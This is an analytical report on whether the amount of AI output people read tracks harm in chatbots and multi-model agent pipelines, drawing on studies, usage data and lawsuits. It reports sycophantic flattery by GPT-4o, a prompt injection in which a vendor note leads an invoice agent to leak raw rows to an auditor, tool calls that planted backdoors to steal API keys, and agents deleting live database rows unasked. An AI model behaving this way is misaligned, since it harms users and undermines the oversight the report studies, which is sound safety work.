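# Does Human Exposure to AI Outputs Track Risk in Multi-Model Pipelines?

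## What the assumption says and how a model's output comes to affect people

A multi-model pipeline is a system in which one AI model's output becomes the input of another model, or of software that acts on it. Businesses use such pipelines to write code, answer customers and process documents. A person may read almost none of what the models in a pipeline produce, whereas a chatbot's user reads nearly everything. Many methods for testing and overseeing language models were developed when the product was text for someone to read, and they are based on the assumption that the outputs to worry about are the ones people see.

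A firm might pay its suppliers with the help of three models. The first reads forty invoices and the accompanying emails, and records the supplier, amount and bank account for each invoice. The second condenses these notes into a list of payments due. The third works through the list and sends instructions to the firm's banking software. When the run ends, a manager sees one line on a screen: "40 invoices processed."

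Each of the three is an agent, a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions and respond to their results. If the third agent gives part of its task, such as looking up an exchange rate, to another agent that reports back, that helper is a subagent. The instruction to the banking software is a tool call, an output that makes software do something, such as run code, send an email or query a database. The notes and the payment list are intermediate outputs, which pass to another model or program without being presented to a person as the result. A model may also write out its reasoning, called its "chain of thought", while working towards an answer.

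Suppose the first agent copies one account number wrongly, so the money goes to a stranger and a supplier goes unpaid. The manager had direct exposure to one output, the closing line, which did no harm. The supplier saw no output at all but was harmed through indirect influence, which occurs when an output affects someone who never saw it, by changing what another model, program or decision-maker does.

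Review or an authorisation check could have stopped the payment. In review, a person or a model examines an output with the power to correct or stop it. The manager glanced at the screen only after the money had left, so this was exposure without review. An authorisation check is a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that determines whether an action may run, regardless of the models' outputs. For example, the banking software could refuse any account number that is not already on file. Afterwards, the firm could work out what happened from a trace, a linked record of the inputs, outputs and actions of every step in one run. It could also set up a monitor, an automated system, often itself a model, that reads traces and raises alerts.

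Testing could also have helped, depending on how much of the pipeline it covered. A component test examines one model or step alone, and might show that the first agent copies 999 out of 1,000 account numbers correctly. A system test examines the whole pipeline, including what passes between steps, and might show that neither of the other two agents ever questions an account number that differs from last month's.

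### Two versions of the assumption

Under the strong version of the assumption, risk rises and falls with how much output people see. The invoice pipeline would then be close to harmless, because it shows one line to one person. A firm could also make any system safer by showing people less of its output.

The weak version of the assumption is only that exposure is a good enough guide to where to look for risk, so an evaluator with limited time does well to start with the outputs that reach the most people. Under this version, unread output can still do damage.

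One well-documented case of serious harm from output that nobody read is enough to refute the strong version of the assumption. It would not refute the weak version, which is only that ranking steps by readership roughly ranks them by risk. Refuting that requires showing that the ranking regularly directs evaluators away from the steps where the harm lies. There is also a practical argument for the weak version, because counting readers takes much less work than tracing consequences through several models, and a rough guide can be useful even when it sometimes misleads.

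The weak version could also hold among systems of one type but fail across types. Between two similar chatbots, the one with fifty times the users probably does more total harm. But it does not follow that either chatbot poses more risk than a payment agent whose output no one reads.

### Harmful-text evaluation

The early tests of language-model harm were benchmarks, each with a fixed set of texts to feed to a model and a procedure for scoring its output. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, sorted seventeen of them by six characteristics, one of which was who suffers the harm. The texts were mostly single sentences, tweets and short questions. The scoring covered things a reader would notice in the output, such as a toxic remark, a stereotype or a false claim.

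Rauh and colleagues distinguished four recipients of harm: the subject a text refers to, its reader, the author it appears to speak for, and society at large. They classified the subject as a recipient in fourteen of the seventeen benchmarks and the reader in four. They also stated explicitly that a model's output can harm people who never see it. A stereotype can hurt a group even if no member of the group reads it, and a model that helps with weapons research can hurt people whom no text mentions.

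The assumption about exposure entered through the method, because these benchmarks scored a passage of text by its content, with little or no account of what anyone would do with it. Rauh and colleagues recognized this limitation. They distinguished representational harm, where a text portrays someone unfairly, from allocational harm, where resources or opportunities such as loans and jobs are distributed inequitably, and they found no benchmark that directly measured allocational harm. A test could check whether an output endorsed a conspiracy theory, but not whether such outputs weakened a democracy.

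Their exception is also narrower than it may look. When a stereotype harms a group whose members never read it, the harm usually still happens because other people read the text and treat the group worse. In the invoice pipeline, no person reads the output between the error and the loss.

A year later, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) came closer to that situation in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They borrowed three terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of an adverse outcome, a harm is the outcome itself, and a risk combines the likelihood that the hazard turns into harm with the size of the impact. For example, a swimming pool is a hazard, and a non-swimmer drowning in it is a harm. Under this scheme, a model's behaviour is only ever a hazard, and its risk depends on where someone uses the model.

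Each of their "risk cards" therefore has a field for what must happen before harm occurs. "Not all outputs present a risk simply from being read," they wrote. Hate speech can harm a reader directly, but a publisher faces legal risk only if it publishes the speech without disavowing it. A fake comment causes harm when someone posts it among many others as genuine opinion. If a model leaks its confidential instructions, the harm comes when an outsider recognises them as real and exploits them. The list of people at risk includes "external groups" described in a text, who may not know it exists.

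Derczynski and colleagues told assessors to ask, among other things, how public the outputs would be and what people would use them for before a deployment. The strong version of the assumption keeps only the question about publicity. The test they recommended, though, was a person typing prompts and reading the replies, recorded as pairs of prompt and output. This is a component test, which suits a translation app, their example of a system to assess, better than three agents in a row.

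### Reading as a cause of harm and as a check on it

Exposure can be how harm occurs, as with abuse, bad medical advice or some of the harms of chatbot use, but it can also let someone catch an error before it does damage. In a count of human readers, the person misled by a false claim and the editor who removes it each add one to the total. If a firm hides its intermediate outputs from staff, exposure falls, and so do both the chance of distressing or misleading the staff and the chance that somebody notices a wrong account number. Across many systems, a measured link between exposure and harm could therefore be positive, negative or flat, depending on which effect was more common in the sample.

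A simple sum helps to keep the roles apart. It is a bookkeeping device, not an established formula or a research finding:

**expected harm = harm through reading + harm through actions + harm through what other models do with the output**

"Expected" has its usual meaning in probability: the size of each possible harm times its chance of happening, added up over all possible harms. Each loss counts once, under the output where the error began. If the third agent in the invoice pipeline garbles a correct account number while writing its tool call, the loss belongs under actions. If the first agent miscopied the number and the others passed it along, the loss belongs under what other models did with the output.

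Some invented numbers show how the terms compare. A message goes to 1,000,000 readers, each of whom has a 1 in 10 million chance of suffering a harm of size 10:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 10 = 1

Nobody reads a certain command that an agent issues, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of size 5,000:

1/1,000 × 5,000 = 5

The message has a million readers and the command has none, but the command's expected harm is five times as high. If each reader instead had a 1 in 1 million chance of harm, the message would score 10 and rank first on both measures. The calculation therefore shows only that ranking by readers and ranking by expected harm can give different results. How often they differ in practice is an empirical question. The calculation also treats a single loss of 5,000 as equivalent to 500 losses of 10, which a hospital or a bank might not accept.

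Harm through other models takes a longer calculation, because several things have to go wrong in turn. Say the first agent's note is wrong 1 time in 100, the later agents carry the mistake forward half the time, and the banking software lets through 1 bad payment in 10. For a loss of size 1,000 the expected harm is

1/100 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1,000 = 0.5

Only the 1 in 100 figure describes the first agent. The other two factors describe the models and software downstream, so testing the first agent on its own doesn't measure them.

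Human review reduces expected harm. Suppose the commands an agent issues in a day would cause an expected harm of 5 if no one reviewed them. If a reviewer reads a randomly chosen share *r* of the commands before they run and catches a share *c* of the bad ones among them, the expected harm falls to 5 × (1 − *rc*). Reading a fifth of the commands and catching half the bad ones lowers it to 4.5. Reading all of them at the same catch rate lowers it to 2.5, though the catch rate might well drop as the reviewer reads more. Now suppose that one command in every hundred accounts for half of the day's expected harm, and that the reviewer can tell which ones these are. Reading only those commands, at the same catch rate, lowers the expected harm to 5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.75, which is a better result than reading a random fifth and takes a twentieth of the reading.

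The gain in that last case comes from knowing where the harm is. Under the weak version of the assumption, we can use readership to locate the harm, but this doesn't work for commands that nobody reads.

Some errors escape any reviewer who looks at outputs one at a time. Rauh and colleagues distinguished instance harms, which a single output causes, from distributional harms, which appear only in aggregate. Their example was the sentence "he was a doctor", which is unobjectionable on its own but reflects a bias if the model makes doctors male far more often than not across many outputs. Some measures also reduce harm without anyone reading the outputs. For example, an authorisation check that blocks unknown bank accounts lowers the expected loss without changing people's or other models' exposure to outputs.

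### How much text models process for machines

If people still read most of what models produce, the assumption might work well enough in practice. The available figures count the tokens that models take in and put out. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word.

The largest public series comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. According to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026), OpenRouter's traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% by the following November. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agent use overtook human use on 6 February 2026 and was about seven times human use in the last week of September. Other published ratios are lower. The trade site PPC Land reported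 nearly five to one in August, and Downing's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) gave 7.3 trillion agent tokens against 1.4 trillion human ones.

These totals include both input and output tokens, and agents use far more input than output. At every step, an agent resends its whole context to the model: its instructions, tool descriptions, opened files and the history of its tool calls. The model's provider caches the repeated part to avoid processing it again. OpenRouter reports that cached input made up just under 90% of agent tokens in September, up from about 60% in January. Output, including written reasoning, made up around 1%, compared with around 12% for human use.

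For every 100 tokens of human use, there were about 700 of agent use. Twelve of the 100 were output, compared with about seven of the 700. On these rounded shares, agents on OpenRouter produced somewhat less new text than the models that people used directly. The two amounts would be equal if the agents' output share were 1.7%, and the comparison leaves out a group of "mixed" customers. Still, almost all of the extra tokens in agent use were input.

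OpenRouter describes agents rereading their own work dozens or even hundreds of times during a task. A mistake that an agent writes down early can therefore go back into the model at each later step, and each time it could affect an action. But much of this traffic is one agent rereading its own context, so the totals do not measure how much text passes from one model to another.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, with ChatGPT for three groups of users over the 28 days ending 11 June 2026. It counts only output tokens, which avoids the problem of cached input.

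| Users | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

The gap between the two columns comes from a few heavy users. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but only 26.8% for the average engineer. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* concluded that most people who use AI are still chatting with it. In the organisations in the study, most people have conversations with AI even though agents produce most of the text.

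Most of the study's authors work for OpenAI, and two others were its paid contractors. They warn that OpenAI's staff, who have cheap access and plenty of training, are unlike the staff of a typical organisation. Another OpenAI publication, *Enterprise signals*, gives nearly the same share for business customers in June, 64%, but it isn't independent confirmation because it also draws on the company's own usage data. OpenRouter's limitation is its small share of traffic, which SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, reporting an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, puts at roughly 1% of the world total.

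None of these figures measures whether anyone read the output. OpenRouter classes each customer key as agentic, human or mixed from signals such as how often it calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. These signals indicate how a key is used, but not who reads the results. A developer may read an agent's code line by line, and a chat user may paste an answer into a spreadsheet without reading it. Codex and ChatGPT also overlap in their use of tools. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex exchanges involved a tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter traffic, used only metadata, such as timing, token counts and whether a request used tools. The researchers could not see the prompts or replies, let alone what happened on the customer's screen. They also counted reasoning tokens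 as output, so a large output total can include long stretches of reasoning that the user may never have opened.

The Codex study contains indirect signs that reading has not kept pace with output. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than fifty times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and it is hard to believe that the same person read fifty times as much. The company's heaviest users, those at the 99th percentile, had agents running for a combined 71 hours in an average day. One person could not watch all of that work as it happened, but could check the results at the end.

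Token counts are no better as a measure of stakes. OpenAI cautions that they measure business value imperfectly, since a short reply can be worth much more than a long one. They are also an imperfect measure of damage, since a tool call that sends a supplier's money to the wrong account may be thirty tokens long.

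## Chatbot conversations, where reading is how harm occurs

A chatbot's output usually does nothing until the user reads or hears it. Any harm then comes from the user believing it, relying on it or being moved by it. Almost all the expected harm in the sum set out earlier therefore falls under "harm through reading", and a chatbot with no users scores zero. If risk tracks exposure anywhere, it should do so here. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT.

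### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to an updated version of GPT-4o. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains the model by scoring its replies to prompts with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

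OpenAI's automated tests mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who then tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later admitted this was a mistake.

Staff watched the early feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

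OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. They shared one default personality, so a single training decision could change what a huge number of people read before anyone knew its effects. That is a good reason to pay attention to readership. But ChatGPT had about as many readers a week earlier, when its replies were more balanced. OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how many people the update had hurt, so the amount of harm is unknown.

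Having people read more replies before launch might not have helped. The users in the A/B test read the replies, and their approval counted in favour of the launch. People who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to report flattery as a fault. The expert testers did notice that something seemed off, but they had no power to stop the release.

### Time spent with a chatbot

Exposure can mean how many people read a model's output or how much of it each person reads. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the second kind of exposure, with 981 people. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

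The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation. Participants could discuss anything, or were given either a personal or a non-personal topic each day. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

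Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, reported more problematic use and socialised less, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Average daily use was 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. But participants chose how long to talk, so the findings on heavier use are only correlations. Someone going through a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect.

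The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible.

The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about format. At equal daily use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, by about a tenth of a point or less on scales of four or five points. The text group also spent the least time with the chatbot, 4.4 minutes a day compared with 6.2 for the engaging voice group, so the format with the least exposure had the worst results for a given amount of use. However, the format affected how long people used the chatbot, and the researchers adjusted for that time. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can reintroduce the bias that random assignment is meant to remove.

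Participants' loneliness at the end of the study depended mostly on their loneliness at the start. Those who began one point higher on the loneliness scale finished about 0.88 points higher. In exploratory analyses, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, and those who trusted ChatGPT more, or had used companion chatbots before, became more dependent on it. These results give reason to suspect that vulnerability matters, but they don't show that each extra minute of use harms vulnerable people more than others.

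### Signs of suicidal planning among weekly users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week.

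These figures describe what users wrote to ChatGPT. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, and any product with that many users will have many who are in distress. Rare conversations are also hard to count. Suppose 15 users in every 10,000 are at risk, and a detector finds all 15 but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 25 people, and about ten of them will be false alarms.

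OpenAI also estimated that an update to its model GPT-5 made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less common in live conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult prompts on the subject judged that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental-health topics, and the company was assessing its own product. OpenAI measured what the model wrote and did not track what happened to the readers. Still, if harm is proportional to the number of bad replies, a 65% reduction lowers harm as much as losing 65% of the users would, and the number of users would have to grow almost threefold to cancel it out.

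Some of the risk builds up across many messages that may each look harmless. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which a specially trained model writes for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests, which simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. What a user reads can thus depend partly on a summary that one model wrote for another, and a mistake in that summary could lead to a worse reply.

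### What courts have heard

Several families say conversations with ChatGPT contributed to a death. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide, brought one of the first cases in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not ended them (Fortune, 2025). If that is right, more detection would not have been enough, because a monitor had already flagged the conversations and nothing with the power to intervene had acted.

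OpenAI denied in a court filing that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI used this history to argue that something else caused his death. The same history could equally support the family's case, since a bad reply is more dangerous to a reader who is already at risk.

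In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination, five concern deaths. Most of those who died were adults; their ages were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

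A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in April 2026. His ruling addressed its overlap with related state cases and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. If the allegations about ChatGPT's role are true, the mother died because of conversations her son had with it. The person harmed therefore need not be the reader, even in chat, although the harm here still depended on someone reading.

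Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida in June, and private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

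The family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, is among the new plaintiffs. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had led his son to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. When KQED published the report on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

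### Persuasion experiments

Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to receive dangerous advice, but they can randomly assign them different political arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade the participant of a particular position. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the final opinions of this group with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

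Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the conversations' effect remained. Reading a model's output can therefore have a lasting effect on what people think, though this is not necessarily harmful, since the new opinion may be better founded than the old one.

The results also show how much persuasion depends on what the chatbot writes. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, shifted opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

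The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Its conversations contained 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, although each conversation had one reader in both cases.

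The false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Persuasion seemed to come from making a large number of claims.

In some conditions, one model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Participants never saw the rejected replies, so counting readers would not detect the selection that made the conversation more persuasive and less accurate.

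Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would sustain long political conversations with a model outside a paid study. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Its first study compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The paper found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. The number of people who will have such conversations, which is a measure of exposure, therefore matters more than it would if models were weak persuaders.

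### When counting readers works

The case for the assumption does not require every reader to face the same danger. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% are vulnerable. In a given week 2% of the vulnerable users receive a bad reply, and 1 in 1,000 of those suffers serious harm:

100,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 3 people a week

All the harm falls on a tiny minority, but if the number of users doubles and the other three figures stay the same, the number of people harmed doubles to six. The number of readers tracks harm here because the average chance of harm per reader is stable, even though individual chances differ enormously.

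Readership is also useful when nobody knows the chance that an output will harm a reader. If an update seriously harms one user in a million, a test on 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including anyone harmed, but a launch to 500 million would harm about 500. Before launch, the developer cannot measure the chance of harm but does know roughly how many people will read the output. A large readership therefore justifies more testing and a slower rollout, and is one reason some laws set thresholds by number of users.

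The calculation fails when the chance per reader changes. Imagine a companion app with 5 million users, 6% of them vulnerable, and the same chances of a bad reply and of serious harm:

5,000,000 × 0.06 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 6 people a week

The app has a twentieth as many readers as the chatbot but causes twice the harm. Within a single product, harm can also rise while readership falls if an update makes bad replies more common or if more people in distress start using it.

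Evaluators also cannot use readership to choose which of a single chatbot's conversations to examine, since almost every reply has exactly one reader. OpenAI's clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a random sample of 1,800 messages would have included about one such message.

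## Agents' tool calls and whether people are involved where the risk is

Unlike a chatbot's reply, a tool call takes effect whether or not anyone reads it. People are involved in tool calls mainly as supervisors, who approve a call beforehand, watch the agent work or check the result. For agents, the weak version of the assumption would hold if people were most involved in the riskiest calls.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers' software uses the company's Claude models. It also examines sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026.

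### How Anthropic scored the calls

Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, using context such as the system prompt and the conversation so far. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level and uses the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements. It then grouped similar actions into clusters, excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, and averaged the scores in each remaining cluster.

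Tool calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while those that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. A cluster of calls that planted backdoors to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary development work, scored high on both, at 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many calls of this kind were security tests, but it could not tell tests from real use.

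Overall, most tool calls scored low for risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

These figures are reassuring about the average call, but they don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved. In a sample of this size, about 8,000 calls (0.8%) were irreversible and about 270,000 (27%) had no person involved. Those totals would be the same whether all of the irreversible calls had a person involved or none did. The cluster averages can also hide risky calls. If 990 calls in a cluster score 1 for risk and ten score 10, the average is only 1.09.

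Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. It suggested two reasons for the difference: approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Complexity and risk are different, so this finding does not show that people are absent where the danger is. Anthropic's examples of high complexity were finding unknown security flaws and writing a compiler, and only the first is obviously dangerous. Its example of minimal complexity was editing a line of code, which could be dangerous if that line contained the account number to which a firm sends its payments.

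Human involvement in a tool call also does not mean that someone read the output. Claude inferred involvement from the text around each call, which often includes something a person wrote even when nobody is steering the agent, as when an agent moderates users' messages. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, though they could still miss people who check an agent's work later, outside the context Claude could see. Anthropic also had no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so Claude judged each call without knowing what the whole series of actions achieved.

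### What experienced users do

Claude Code sessions provide more information about supervision, though nearly all of them involve software. During these sessions, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions switched to full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the period between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

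That may be right, but the reasons for interrupting give it only partial support. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons are mostly about getting the work done. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns, and users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

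### Why supervised calls can look more dangerous

Even if we knew exactly which calls people had read, comparing harm in read and unread calls could mislead us, because firms assign people to tasks that look risky.

Suppose a hypothetical firm's agents make 100,000 routine calls, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious loss, and 1,000 payments, each with a 1 in 100 chance. A person must approve every payment and stops half of the bad ones, while no one checks the routine calls. On average, the payments cause five losses and the routine calls cause one. The loss rate is therefore 500 times as high where people are involved, even though their involvement prevents five more losses.

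The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If experienced developers auto-approve more and also write clearer instructions, unsupervised sessions could have fewer accidents than supervised ones, even though supervision helps prevent accidents.

In the invented firm, human involvement indicates which calls are risky, so the weak version of the assumption holds. This is because somebody had already ranked the calls by risk. An evaluator who looks for risk where people review calls is relying on the firm's own judgement and will miss whatever the firm missed.

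Real data have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval with auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action may run. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous. The percentages also depend on what else the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of sessions with serious harm would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

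### Approving without reviewing

A person who clicks "approve" without reading has the power to stop an action but has not examined it, so this isn't review.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were acceptable. Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. An experimenter would have to plant a bad permission prompt to find out whether users read them.

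Partway through coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer guarding a live database might do better. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, though, because the stakes stayed the same throughout the session. Differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few might explain some of it. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default.

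Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This approval fatigue compounds automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

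Better approval prompts help, but the request itself may not show the risk. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user has told it to send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who reads the whole request still has no reason to refuse.

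Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve such decisions each, half of them unsafe, with one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
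| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence gave a further estimated reduction of 7.9 points, but this could be chance, since the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short prompt. A user who faces hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to spend half a minute on each.

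Reviewing finished work is also hard. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a planted defect. When the defect passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. Of the confidence ratings they gave when they failed to fix it, 79% were 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

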